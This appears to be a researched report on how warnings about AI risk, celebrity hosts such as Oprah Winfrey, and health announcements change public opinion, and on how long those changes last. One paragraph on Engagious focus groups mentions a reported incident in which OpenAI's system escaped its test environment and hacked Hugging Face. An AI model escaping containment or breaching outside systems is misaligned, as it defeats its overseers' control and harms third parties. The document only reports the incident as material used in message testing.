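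The familiarity categories may also be unreliable, because Kestin and Soares asked about prior familiarity only after the event. Someone who had just learned a lot might well decide that they had known only "a little" beforehand, which would put the people most affected by the talk in the top row. Only one of the 89 said they had heard nothing about the subject before, so the results can't show the effect of a true first exposure. The pattern is consistent with newcomers changing their opinions most, but it doesn't show whether the next speaker could have changed them back.

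Forty people answered the first survey but could not be matched with a second. If some of them were unimpressed and left early, the average rise is too high. Those who stayed also heard one of the study's authors argue the case. But they became more confident in their estimates as well as more worried, so the event at least didn't leave them confused. The increase in confidence was largest among people who had heard only a little about the subject before.

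### One-sided and balanced presentations

Documentary makers often try to be fair by including someone who disagrees. The small amount of evidence on AI risk suggests that this more than cancels out the warning, leaving viewers less worried than they were before the programme.

In its first round, AI Impacts printed counterarguments under each argument for AI risk. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change theirs. If those who changed their estimates were equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would occur only about once in 80 tries. When AI Impacts removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates went up overall. However, different people answered in different rounds, and AI Impacts did not randomly assign who saw the counterarguments, so something else about the first round could have contributed to the lower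 estimates.

Zaller's model can explain how an argument for a danger, followed by objections, could be more reassuring than no argument at all. A question about extinction already brings frightening ideas to mind, so people's first estimates are high. The argument then repeats what they were already thinking, but the objections are new to many of them. The objections also came last, which may have given them extra weight. A reader of the results proposed adding a reply to each objection, but admitted that this might just push opinion back the other way.

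A public debate on 22 June 2023 moved its audience away from concern about AI risk. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark, two well-known researchers who warn about AI, argued before a Canadian audience against Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who reject the idea that AI is an existential threat. According to *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, 67% of the audience started on the side of Bengio and Tegmark. Global Nerdy reports that the other side had gained 4% of the vote by the end. The shift was small, and LeCun and Mitchell had more people to win over than their opponents did, since two-thirds of the audience was already worried.

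The Harvard event was partly balanced too. The moderator raised objections, such as the possibility that language models will understand human values better than earlier systems because they learn from human writing. Kestin and Soares speculate that this kind of point may have meant more to the two experts, the only group in which nobody became more worried.

Newcomers can also move towards optimism. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes a forum for Meta, a large AI developer, in which people from several countries discussed AI chatbots in 166 small video groups. Each country had a separate control group. Participants came away with a more positive view of AI's impact, especially those who had known little about AI. The forum was about how companies should design chatbots, and didn't focus on extinction. But if newcomers become more worried after an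 hour with a man who thinks AI will kill everyone, as at Harvard, and more positive after discussing chatbot design, these shifts are weak evidence for the strength of either case.

Some balanced coverage still leaves people more worried than before. Johanna found that the mixed article, which described the danger and then the efforts to prevent it, raised perceived risk, though by less than the fearful one. An article about promising safety measures implies that the danger is real, whereas a guest's dismissal implies that it isn't. If this distinction holds for television, a programme that follows a warning with a plan to prevent the danger would leave viewers more worried than before, while one that follows it with a confident rebuttal might leave them less worried.

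In Winfrey's 2024 programme, Altman assured her that AI's usefulness would outweigh its drawbacks. At her 2026 town hall, no one in the studio made a comparable case for AI, and guests proposed laws and boycotts. On this evidence, the town hall should have worried viewers more. But no one has tested either programme's effect on viewers, and the two differed in many other ways.

### Which warnings people respond to

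Convincing people that AI is dangerous and getting them to do something about it may require different messages. In October 2025, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to get them to act, for instance by signing a petition or writing to a politician. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling.

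Of the six message themes, jobs ranked first overall, children second, and existential risk last. Even among 18- to 24-year-olds, existential risk ranked only fourth. This agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people consider immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

A ranking can't show that a message changes anyone's opinion, though. One message has to come last even if all 18 would have made people more worried or more active. The top message may also be one people already agreed with, so hearing it would change little. Three messages are also a weak basis for judging a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it moved the mental health theme well down the ranking. Without it, participants would have picked the theme's other messages as best and worst about equally often.

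Describing a recent incident may make catastrophic risk feel less abstract. In late July 2026, the opinion research firm Engagious tested a script on focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found these warnings fairly convincing and conservatives did not. For a second round in August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's system escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard about the incident. Many were horrified and no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering.

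Engagious describes the effect as sizable but gives no figures. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber, which AI users didn't believe about themselves, and admitting that the risks sound like science fiction. The effect therefore can't all be attributed to the Hugging Face story. But the weakness of the executives' warnings fits the results from AI Impacts, where an appeal to expert opinion was the least effective of the eleven arguments. A reader of that poll suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because the argument mentioned experts who put the chance of extinction at around 5%, and participants had already given an average of 24%.

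A message may not need a real incident if it has a memorable person. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, Ward and colleagues describe a study of 1,794 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Each read one short story about a harm such as a deepfake or a chatbot that gives dangerous advice. Some stories followed a single victim, and others used statistics to show the scale of the problem. Concern rose after every story, but more after those with a single victim. The most compelling story, about a nerve agent designed by AI, was the only one that didn't come from a news report. Ward and colleagues don't say how large any of these effects were, so a single victim may add a lot or very little.

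People may not need to worry about catastrophe to support AI regulation. In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that participants supported six policies, including mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they were worried about catastrophic risks. A programme that failed to convince its audience that AI could end humanity could still leave them supporting much of what its makers want.

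### Why the estimates differ

Several of these studies measured roughly how dangerous people think AI is, but they got quite different numbers. To make them easier to compare, the last column of the table gives each change as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest possible answers. The conversion is crude because a step on a scale of agreement is not equivalent to a step in probability.

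| Study | Message | Compared with | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | Five headlines | People who read none | 0.25 to 0.28 on a 1–5 scale | 6–7% |
| Travis M. | Detailed descriptions | People who read short ones | 0.14 on a 0–4 scale | 3.5% |
| AI Impacts | One short argument | The same people before | 1.3 points | 1.3% |
| Existential Risk Observatory, 2022 | One article or video | The same people before | 6.8 points | 6.8% |
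| Existential Risk Observatory, 2023 | One article or video | The same people before | 4 to 11 points | 4–11% |
| Kestin and Soares | An hour-long event | The same people before | 6 points | 6% |

The length of the message explains part of this. A paragraph on a survey page moved opinion less than an article or a video did. But an hour-long presentation at Harvard moved it no more than a CNN clip, probably because of the audience. Nearly half of the matched Harvard audience said they already knew the arguments well, and people who start at 50% have less room to move up than people who start at 13.5%.

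The studies' dates may also help explain the drop from 6.8 points in the Observatory's first survey to 1.3 in the AI Impacts poll. The Observatory's first participants answered in December 2022, when few people named AI unprompted as a possible cause of extinction. By the time of the later studies, many more people had heard the case for AI risk, and this earlier exposure, called pretreatment, would make the same article look weaker. The drop could also reflect the difference between a full article and a short argument.

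The answer format can also affect how much people seem to change their minds in response to the same argument. AI Impacts had some participants set their probability with a slider and others choose from buttons. Those using the slider changed their answers far more often, in both directions, because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those using buttons gave much lower initial estimates.

The largest reported shifts come from asking people whether their views have changed. In the pilot experiment described in *Effective AI Outreach*, participants spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. When AI Impacts compared people's answers before and after an argument, only 20% had gone up. The material was different, but that probably doesn't explain such a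 large gap. It is more likely that people who have just read about a danger say they are more concerned when asked, either out of politeness or because the danger is on their mind.

Most people don't change their estimate, so an average change of 6 points reflects a minority who move by much more than that. At Harvard, 61% of the matched audience gave the same estimate before and after, as did 65% in the AI Impacts poll.

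The randomized experiments are the best guide, and they suggest that a short one-sided warning raises perceived danger by at most several percent of the scale right after people read it. A television special might have a larger effect because it lasts longer and has pictures, voices and a host the audience knows. But the effect might also be smaller, because viewers can talk over the programme or leave the room, and because programmes like Winfrey's mix the warning with demonstrations and good news. To find out, a researcher would have to pay a random half of a large group to watch the whole programme.

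## Whether a famous host changes the effect

Even an experiment that paid people to watch the whole of Winfrey's special would not show how much of its effect came from Winfrey. A famous host could matter in four ways:

- More people watch because of the host.
- Some of them would never have chosen a programme about AI.
- Viewers may believe more of what they hear because they trust the host.
- The host can attract guests whom other presenters can't get, and decides what to ask them.

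A researcher could measure the effect of trust by showing two groups the same interviews, one with Winfrey and one with an unknown presenter. But the experiment wouldn't measure the effect of Winfrey's ability to draw an audience or her choice of guests, because the researcher would recruit both groups and show them the same guests. Suppose a warning about AI makes 4% of viewers more worried, whoever presents it. The experiment would show no difference between the hosts, yet a host with 8 million viewers would worry 320,000 people, while one with 500,000 viewers would worry 20,000.

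Most research on celebrity influence records what the public did after a famous person spoke, so it cannot separate the different ways in which fame could matter.

### Winfrey and the votes for Obama

Winfrey endorsed Barack Obama on 1 May 2007, eight months before voting began for the Democratic presidential nomination. She had never endorsed a candidate before. The economists Garthwaite and Moore (2012), in *Can Celebrity Endorsements Affect Political Outcomes?*, estimated how many votes she won him.

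They estimated how many Winfrey fans lived in each county from its 2005 sales of *O, The Oprah Magazine*. Winfrey had no public connection with Obama that year, so nobody was buying the magazine because of him. They then compared counties that were similar in race, age, income, education and many other characteristics. Obama did better where the magazine sold more. In states with ordinary primary elections, 10% higher sales were associated with a vote share about 0.34 percentage points higher. A second measure of Winfrey's influence, the jump in local sales of books she recommended, gave similar results.

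From this, Garthwaite and Moore estimated that the endorsement brought Obama 1,015,559 votes, with a confidence interval from about 420,000 to 1.6 million. His lead over Hillary Clinton in the states they studied was about 279,000.

The calculation assumes that nothing else about places with many Winfrey fans made them favour Obama in 2008. Three checks support this assumption. Sales of Winfrey's magazine did not predict how well Democrats had done in three earlier rounds of Senate elections. Counties that bought a lot of *Self*, a magazine with similar readers, were less favourable to Obama. After the endorsement, the number of donations to Obama rose more in counties where Winfrey's magazine sold well. But the check on Obama's 2004 Senate primary covers only the 102 counties of Illinois, and its margin of error is so wide that it could easily have missed an existing link between Winfrey's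 readers and his voters.

The same method implies that the endorsement brought out 2.2 million extra voters, or about one in every 15 people who voted, which is hard to believe. Garthwaite and Moore suggest that fans may have brought spouses and friends along, but magazine sales might also partly reflect how excited a county's voters were about an unusually close contest.

Even a million votes is only about 3% of those cast. Before the voting, 23% of Democrats told the Pew Research Center that the endorsement would make them more likely to support Obama, though many of them presumably preferred him anyway. Garthwaite and Moore think their estimate is probably an upper bound for celebrity endorsements in general, since few celebrities have Winfrey's influence.

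### What the book club did to reading

In *Demand Spillovers, Combative Advertising, and Celebrity Endorsements*, Garthwaite (2014) examined 25 selections for Oprah Winfrey's televised book club between 2001 and 2010. In the week after she announced a title, its sales were about 6,000% above their earlier level. Half a year later, they were still about 390% above it. Books that had sold few copies before gained far more in percentage terms than books that were already popular.

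Presenters other than Winfrey can also raise a book's sales. The morning show *Today* started a book club in 2002, and sales of its picks also jumped, though by less and for a shorter time than sales of Winfrey's. *Today* had about 5 million viewers in 2008, compared with Winfrey's 7.5 million. The comparison isn't perfect because guest authors chose the *Today* books and tended to pick recent ones whose sales were already rising.

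Total book sales did not rise. In the eight weeks after one of Winfrey's announcements, sales of adult fiction were about 2% lower than usual, which could be chance. Sales of mysteries, action novels and romances were about 5% lower. Garthwaite assumes that the announcements didn't coincide with slumps in the book trade, and sales of children's fiction stayed level, which supports that assumption. His method can also detect growth, since it shows total sales rising by 37% in the week of a new Harry Potter novel.

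So Winfrey seems to have changed what existing readers bought, without creating many new readers. The areas that responded most to her choices normally bought more romances and thrillers and fewer classics, but people there were now buying Tolstoy. This is good evidence that a popular host can lead an audience to a subject it would not have chosen. The equivalent for the AI special would be someone who planned to watch ordinary evening television and watched Sam Altman instead.

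Other books by the same authors also sold better, by about 53% in the first week. This increase had nearly doubled by the twelfth week, while sales of the recommended books were falling. Publishers told Garthwaite that by then people had finished the first book and wanted another. Winfrey's recommendation got people to try an author, but their opinion of the book also affected whether they bought another. If an AI programme works the same way, much of its later influence will depend on what viewers read and hear next.

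### Colonoscopies and genetic tests

In March 2000 the television journalist Katie Couric, whose husband had died of colon cancer at 42, had a colonoscopy (a camera examination of the colon) live on *Today*, as part of a week of items about the disease. Cram, Fendrick and colleagues (2003), in *The impact of a celebrity promotional campaign*, found that among about 400 American doctors, the number of colonoscopies per doctor then rose 21%, from 15.0 to 18.1 a month. Among 44,000 members of a health plan, the monthly rate rose from 1.3 to 1.8 per 1,000.

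There was no comparison group that hadn't seen the programme, so something else might have caused the rise. But the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Celebrity spokespersons can have a substantial impact on cancer screening rates* reports that screening for breast and prostate cancer did not increase among the plan's members, which makes a general enthusiasm for check-ups an unlikely explanation.

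The higher rate of colonoscopies lasted at least nine months, until the doctors' records end in December 2000. Individual viewers may not have stayed worried that long. Doctors recommend a colonoscopy only every ten years, so the people who had one in December were mostly different from those who had one in April. Some may have been waiting for an appointment, and others may have gone because a friend had.

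On 14 May 2013, the actress Angelina Jolie revealed in the *New York Times* that she had had both breasts removed because she carried a faulty BRCA1 gene, which greatly increases the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. Noar, Althouse and colleagues found in *Cancer information seeking in the digital age* that internet searches for general information about breast cancer more than doubled around that day.

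Desai and Jena (2016), in *Do celebrity endorsements matter?*, examined the insurance claims of 9.5 million American women. Daily BRCA tests rose from 0.71 per 100,000 women in the 15 working days before Angelina Jolie's article to 1.13 in the 15 working days after it. Testing had hardly changed in the same weeks of 2012, and after adjusting for this, Desai and Jena estimated the increase at 64%. That was about 4,500 extra tests nationally in those 15 days, according to the Genomics Education Programme's *Genomics and the 'Angelina Jolie effect'*.

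*The Angelina Jolie effect* (Evans, Barwell and colleagues, 2014) tracks referrals for a family history of breast cancer at 21 British centres and cites weekly figures from three Australian states. Together with those for the book club, these figures allow a rough calculation of how much of an initial jump remained about six months later.

| | Increase at or near the peak | About six months after the announcement | Share of the increase left |
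|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of Winfrey's book choices | 6,000% | 390% | 7% |
| British referrals after Jolie's article | 145% | 32% | 22% |
| Australian referrals after Jolie's article | 211% | 111% | 53% |

The British share is probably too high, because referrals were already 17% above the previous year's level before Jolie's article appeared. Without that 17%, the share would be about 12%. New national guidelines on familial breast cancer came out in the same year and may also have contributed to the rise. As with the colonoscopies, these figures count new people each month, so they don't measure whether the same person still holds a changed view.

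### Whether the right people acted, and what they understood

Among American women who had a BRCA test, the share who went on to have a mastectomy fell from 10% to 7% after Angelina Jolie's article. One interpretation, included in Cancer Research UK's *Breast cancer gene testing in the US rose after Angelina Jolie announcement* (2016), is that the extra tests had not found more women at high risk. Although Jolie reached many people, they may not have been the ones who most needed to hear from her.

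Liede, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Risk-reducing mastectomy rates in the US*, object that Desai and Jena counted women who already had cancer and followed mastectomies for only a few months. They used the same insurance database up to 2016 and excluded women once they developed breast or ovarian cancer. They found that after the article, testing stayed higher and preventive mastectomies increased faster than before. But the acceleration was no longer clear when they also excluded women with the earliest stage of breast cancer, and the trend among women who had been tested did not change. Several of the researchers worked for the drug company Amgen.

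The British evidence is more encouraging. At a clinic in Manchester, about two-thirds of the women referred in 2013 met the criteria for an appointment, a similar share to the previous two years. Evans and colleagues think the existing system for sorting referrals still worked well. Jolie may have prompted the same worry in both countries, and British family doctors may have reassured many low-risk women before they reached a specialist.

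Many people who knew about Jolie's operation did not understand the risk behind it. Newswise's *Awareness of Angelina Jolie's preventive mastectomy not linked to greater knowledge* describes a survey of more than 2,500 Americans three weeks after Jolie's article. Three-quarters knew about the operation, and nearly half of those could recall Jolie's risk of breast cancer. Of those who recalled it, fewer than one in ten knew enough to compare it with an ordinary woman's risk. Some people seemed to have drawn the wrong lesson. Among people with a close relative who had had cancer, 39% of those who knew Jolie's story thought their own risk was above average, compared with 59% of those who didn't know it.

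Researchers asked these questions only once, so the people who had heard of Jolie's operation may have already differed from the rest. An Austrian study found that knowledge did increase after the announcement, according to Pacific Standard's *Angelina Jolie, Health Educator*. Part of the American confusion may come from how the story spread. Only 3.4% of those who knew it had read Jolie's article, while 61% had heard about it from television news. Similarly, if a host spends an hour carefully explaining AI risk, most people may see only a short clip.

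### Trust, and how quickly it fades

Someone who watched Winfrey's talk show for years may feel that they know her, even though she doesn't know them. Researchers call this a parasocial relationship. It could make a warning more persuasive because people tend to listen to their friends, and Winfrey's description of herself as "the surrogate viewer" encourages her audience to see her as a friend.

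This feeling is hard to detect in the health cases. Kami Kosenko and colleagues at North Carolina State University surveyed 356 adults about Jolie to see whether identifying with her mattered. But according to an overview on a PLOS blog, the sample was small and not very representative, and the announcement had little effect on people's interest in testing. Evans and colleagues mention a more suggestive case, that of the British reality-television star Jade Goody. After she died of cervical cancer in her twenties, women aged 26 to 35 were more likely than older women to say her story had influenced their decisions about screening. They may have felt closer to her, or they may have realised that the disease could affect someone their age.

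There is much more research on source credibility, which combines expertise and trustworthiness. Winfrey is not an expert on AI, so her credibility on the subject has to rest on trustworthiness. *Perceived truth of statements and simulated social media postings* cites an experiment in which people read an invented article about superfoods, attributed to the website of either a respected German newspaper or a tabloid. Those who thought it came from the respected paper changed their attitudes more. Kumkale and colleagues' meta-analysis of such studies put the advantage of a credible source at 0.35 to 0.42 standard deviations immediately after the message.

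That is a large effect, but it is the difference between a credible source and one that people distrust. The difference between Winfrey and a competent but unknown presenter is probably smaller. Fame also doesn't guarantee trust. *Biological, psychological and social processes that explain celebrities' influence* cites a 2009 survey in which only 24% of American parents placed even "some trust" in what celebrities say about vaccine safety.

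A speaker's credibility matters most when people have no opinion and can't form one from the message. Its influence also wears off quickly in that situation. People may remember what they heard for longer than they remember who said it, or may stop connecting the two.

A trusted host's advantage can fade with time, which is the idea behind the sleeper effect. Suppose a warning about AI raises worry by 8 points when a trusted host gives it and by 2 points when a distrusted one does. If the increases a month later are 3 and 2, the trusted host's advantage has almost gone. Researchers have found this kind of narrowing fairly reliably. But when the psychologist Carl Hovland and his colleagues wrote about the sleeper effect in 1949, they meant that a message from an untrustworthy source becomes more persuasive with time. In the example, the distrusted host's 2 points would have to grow to, say,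 4. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) describes this version as notoriously difficult to produce or repeat.

For a celebrity programme, the narrowing matters more. It implies that most of what Winfrey's credibility adds on the night will fade, leaving an effect closer to that of an unknown presenter with the same material. She would still have brought the programme a larger audience. The rarer version would matter for guests such as Altman. A viewer who dismisses his reassurance because he sells AI might later forget where the idea came from and feel a little more reassured. However, people may remember the source unusually well when Winfrey's name is in every advertisement for the programme.

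### Messengers on AI risk

To measure the speaker's effect, researchers would need to give people the same words about AI and change only who says them. The Existential Risk Observatory did not do this in its December 2022 surveys, but some of its items featured Elon Musk or Stephen Hawking. Depending on the item, between 26% and 64% of participants became more aware of AI as an extinction risk.

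A CNN video about Hawking's fears did especially well, and one reader of the results attributed this to his reputation as a genius. Another pointed out that most of the video is an interview with James Barrat, a documentary maker who speaks very fluently, and that a CNBC article mostly about Hawking had an unremarkable effect. With 50 people per item, the sample is too small to show which reader is right. The Observatory's later comparison of news outlets has the same weakness.

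Famous names can also fail to persuade. The executives' warnings failed with conservatives in the Engagious focus groups, and appeals to expert opinion did poorly in the AI Impacts poll.

### From a single act to an opinion

Voting, buying a book and having a test are single acts. A sale of *Anna Karenina* counts even if the buyer soon loses interest. But people revise their views of AI risk whenever they read the news, use a chatbot or talk to a colleague. Brief enthusiasm is enough to prompt a single act, but it won't necessarily change what someone tells a pollster six months later.

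The 2008 result is more relevant to AI because it came from a primary. Garthwaite and Moore note that the candidates in a primary have very similar policies, so voters may rely more on an endorsement. In Northwestern University's *Northwestern expert assesses impact of Oprah's DNC appearance*, from 2024, Garthwaite makes the same distinction between that primary and Winfrey's support for Kamala Harris in a general election. Opinions about AI have so far had little to do with party, so a trusted outsider can influence them more. If the parties take opposing sides on AI, Winfrey's influence will probably shrink.

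The closest parallel to a warning about AI may be a remark Winfrey made about beef. During a 1996 programme on mad cow disease, she said that what she had heard had "stopped me cold from eating another burger". Cattle futures fell 10% the next day. Garthwaite cites later research that estimated her comment had half as much effect on futures prices and shoppers' habits as the discovery of the first infected cow in the United States. People repeatedly decide whether to buy beef, and they also revisit their opinion of AI. But shoppers could avoid the danger by choosing chicken, and there is no equally easy way to avoid the risk of losing control of AI.

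At her 2026 town hall, Winfrey did ask her audience to do a single thing, which was to get everyone they knew to watch *The AI Doc*. American cinemas sold roughly 106,000 tickets in the film's first two weeks. When she chose *Anna Karenina* for her book club in 2004, shops sold about 643,000 copies in twelve weeks, up from 12,000 in the twelve weeks before. The film might have sold even fewer tickets without her, and in 2026 she was hosting a podcast rather than the daily television show she had in 2004. Still, the old sales figures don't reliably predict how much Winfrey can help a documentary about AI now.

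## How long a change of opinion lasts

No published experiment on AI risk appears to have included a follow-up survey on a later day. Hoes and Gilardi, Hou and colleagues, and the Existential Risk Observatory all took their last measurements in the same session as the message. After its April 2023 surveys, the Observatory acknowledged that it had examined only short-term effects and called for studies that follow people over time. In a summary of its earlier surveys, it wrote that about half of such effects tend to persist, but it took that figure from research on other subjects.

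Those other subjects include taxes, railways, marijuana, climate change and election candidates. Some effects on people's opinions about them vanished within a week, while others lasted for months, so no single figure can be assumed to apply to AI.

### Five newspaper articles

Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, tested how five real opinion articles affected the views of 3,571 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Some participants read one article, which took two to four minutes, and others read nothing. Everyone answered questions on all five subjects straight away, and again 10 and 30 days later without rereading the article. In a parallel experiment, 2,181 journalists, congressional staff, academics, bankers and other professionals read one of four of the articles or nothing,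 and the only follow-up came after 10 days.

All five articles took libertarian positions. The table shows how far each one moved its readers immediately, in standard deviations.

| Article's argument | Public | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Users should pay for Amtrak trains and other infrastructure | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Politicians bully scientists who question climate alarm | 0.28 | not tested |
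| A flat income tax would help everyone | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Veterans should get money for private health insurance | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Wall Street benefits ordinary consumers | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Average | 0.52 | 0.28 |

The 0.10 could be due to chance. *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)* lists seven sentences in the article that don't match its tables, including one that rounds the two averages to 0.50 and 0.30. None of the corrections changes a conclusion.

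These effects are large. On the main seven-point questions, the public's opinions moved by 7% to 15% of the scale, compared with 6% to 7% for Hoes and Gilardi's headlines about existential risk. Few people have probably heard much about how Amtrak pays for its track, so pretreatment was probably lower than it is with AI.

Ten days later, about half of the effect on the public remained. After 30 days, about half still remained. Coppock (2017), in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, puts the shares at 52.1% and 50.0%, a difference small enough to be chance. That is surprising, because an effect that loses half its size in ten days ought to be nearly gone after a month:

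| Days after reading | If the effect loses the same amount every ten days | If it loses the same share every ten days | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 52% |
| 20 | 0% | 25% | not measured |
| 30 | 0% | 12.5% | 50% |

A fast loss followed by a plateau fits much better. Suppose half of the effect is permanent and the other half shrinks by half every two days. By day 10 the temporary part has halved five times and is down to 1.6% of the original effect. The total is then about 52%, and by day 30 it is 50%. Three measurements aren't enough to establish that this is the right curve, since the temporary part might equally have disappeared within an hour of the survey.

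Coppock and colleagues suggest that the temporary part is priming. People who have just read about Wall Street are thinking about its benefits. A few days later they no longer are, but they still know the argument. This fits Zaller's model. Politeness towards the researchers would also produce the early drop, but neither politeness nor people's memory of their earlier answers would easily explain the plateau. To guard against both possibilities, the researchers gave half of the participants in the ten-day survey another article to read, and Coppock found that it made a negligible difference.

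The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, paid the participants and employed two of the three researchers. Its scholars had also written four of the five articles, but it agreed in advance that the researchers could publish whatever they found. A more important limitation is that participants read what the researchers gave them, while newspaper readers skip articles that look dull or disagreeable. The researchers therefore regard the effects they measured as a possible upper bound.

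### From one month to ten

The change of opinion that remains after the first month probably shrinks over time. The longest follow-ups come from experiments in which an AI system tried to persuade people about ordinary political issues, not the dangers of AI.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults talked for an average of nine minutes with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of a position. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect on their opinions remained.

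*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again, and 2,782 of them gave their views on the same British policies 5 to 10 months after the conversations.

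| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect 5 to 10 months later | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 points | 1.9 points (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human | 7.3 points | 0.4 points (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

The confidence intervals, shown in brackets, are wide. Persistence could be anywhere from about 3% to 26% for AI and from zero to about 26% for humans, so it is unclear whether what people learn from a machine lasts proportionately longer than what they learn from a person. In a separate experiment on donations to Save the Children, Hackenburg and colleagues could not detect any effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

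If both sets of conversations followed the same curve, the effect fell from about 40% at one month to 14% at around ten. At that rate, it would halve roughly every six months. This is much slower than the loss in the first few days, but hardly anything would be left after two years.

### Partisan news a week later

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Jeong, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to ordinary television, which can't adapt to the listener as a conversation does. In July 2021, Americans saw material from MSNBC in favour of breaking up large technology companies, material from Fox News against it, or material about food. One experiment used articles and another used video clips. Participants then picked, from a list of nine companies, the ones they wanted the government to break up. The table compares the MSNBC and Fox News groups with the food group.

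| Material | Companies, straight after | Companies, about a week later |
|---|---|---|
| MSNBC articles | +0.17 (0.03 to 0.31) | +0.24 (0.05 to 0.44) |
| Fox News articles | −0.21 (−0.34 to −0.07) | close to 0 |
| MSNBC video | +0.49 (0.36 to 0.61) | +0.23 (0.05 to 0.40) |
| Fox News video | −0.31 (−0.44 to −0.18) | −0.11 (−0.29 to 0.06) |

After a week, about 47% of the MSNBC video's effect remained, and about 37% of the Fox video's, though the Fox video's remaining effect might have been zero. The results for the two sets of articles show how noisy such figures are. One set's effect apparently grew and the other's disappeared, with no obvious reason for the difference.

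Persistence also depends on the survey question. Right after the Fox video, 64% of viewers wanted to break up at least one company, compared with 77% of those who had watched a cookery clip. A week later the figures were 75% and 77%, so 2 points of the 13-point gap remained, or 15%. For the same people and the same clip, persistence was about 55% on a broader index of attitudes to technology companies.

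An earlier experiment, from November 2017, used articles about legalising marijuana. The Fox article's effect grew from 0.13 standard deviations, with an interval that just included zero, to 0.21 two weeks later. Participants had read a second article of their choice after the first week, which makes the increase even harder to interpret. The MSNBC article had no clear effect at any point.

Many participants did not complete the follow-up surveys. In the marijuana experiment, 61% of participants answered all three surveys. In the 2021 experiments, 39% of the article readers and 54% of the video viewers returned after a week.

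### Effects that vanish within days

The effect of campaign advertising fades much faster than that of an opinion article. *How Quickly We Forget* (Hill, Lo and colleagues, 2013) matched records of where advertisements aired with surveys taken during the 2000 presidential campaign. Half of the effect was gone in about four days. At that rate, about 18% would have been left after ten days and less than 1% after a month, but a small part survived for at least six weeks, so here too the decline slowed. In the 2006 races for governor, the Senate and the House, half of the effect was gone in only one or two days, and nothing detectable survived in the long run.

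Campaigns choose where to advertise, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from an experiment. But Hill and colleagues also cite a randomised test of television advertisements in Texas, which found no effect in the week after people saw them. Kalla and Broockman warn campaigns that voters often forget early attempts at persuasion by election day.

Factual reporting on climate change does not seem to change opinions for much longer. Nyhan, Porter and Wood (2022), in *Time and skeptical opinion content erode the effects of science coverage*, ran a four-round experiment with 2,898 participants in the last round. According to MPR News' *Factual climate change reporting can influence Americans positively, but not for long* (2022), people first read an accurate science article, which improved their understanding and made them more supportive of government action. In the next two rounds, some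 read another science article, some an opinion piece sceptical of climate science, and some an article about the political dispute. In GW Today's *Study*, Porter calls the gains "fleeting" and says the sceptical articles all but eliminated them.

Studies of framing have found both brief and longer-lasting effects. According to Coppock, de Vreese found in 2004 that news about political strategy in the European Union made people 0.44 points more cynical on a five-point scale than news about the issues did. A week later the difference was 0.02 points. But in a 2011 experiment by Lecheler and de Vreese, a text about the economic benefits of admitting Bulgaria and Romania raised support by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, and 0.81 points remained after two weeks. The second effect may have lasted longer because the economic text gave readers a reason to support admission, while the strategy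 story mostly put them in a bad mood about politics.

### New arguments and mere emphasis

Coppock tested that distinction on 18 experiments, most of which repeated earlier work by other researchers. He asked people the same questions again after about ten days, and on average 44% of the effect remained. He sorted the experiments by how he expected them to work, and had registered his predictions for ten of them in advance:

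- Some messages only bring to mind what people already know. He expected these effects to fade, and 18% remained.
- Messages that connect a familiar idea with a new subject, often mixed with a little information, retained 34%.
- Where people mainly got new facts or arguments, 58% of the effect remained.

A few of the individual results show how wide the range is:

| Material | Share left after ten days | Approximate interval |
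|---|---|---|
| Research findings on whether the death penalty deters crime | 93% | 77% to 109% |
| Short web videos for and against a higher minimum wage | 62% | 50% to 74% |
| The consensus view of economists on several policies | 15% | 7% to 23% |
| A gun-control question about public safety or about rights | −6% | −69% to 57% |

(A share above 100% means that the effect may have grown, and a negative one that it may have reversed. Both can happen by chance when the original effect is small.)

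The result for economists is relevant to AI because many warnings about extinction rely on lists of eminent people who are worried. Coppock reasons that a statement of what experts believe tells people the "correct" answer without giving them grounds for it, so they can repeat it a minute later but have little reason to keep believing it.

Large effects were no more durable than small ones, so a film that shocks its audience won't necessarily influence them for longer than one that makes a modest impression. Coppock also found no sleeper effects in the 18 experiments, meaning that no message that did nothing at first had a clear effect later.

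The sorting involved judgement. Coppock admits that, after seeing the results, he would predict weak persistence for the gun-control question and moderate persistence for a set of senators' statements whose effect he had expected to fade. He also predicted that the effect of information about an anti-terrorism law would last, but he already knew that it had lasted in the original study.

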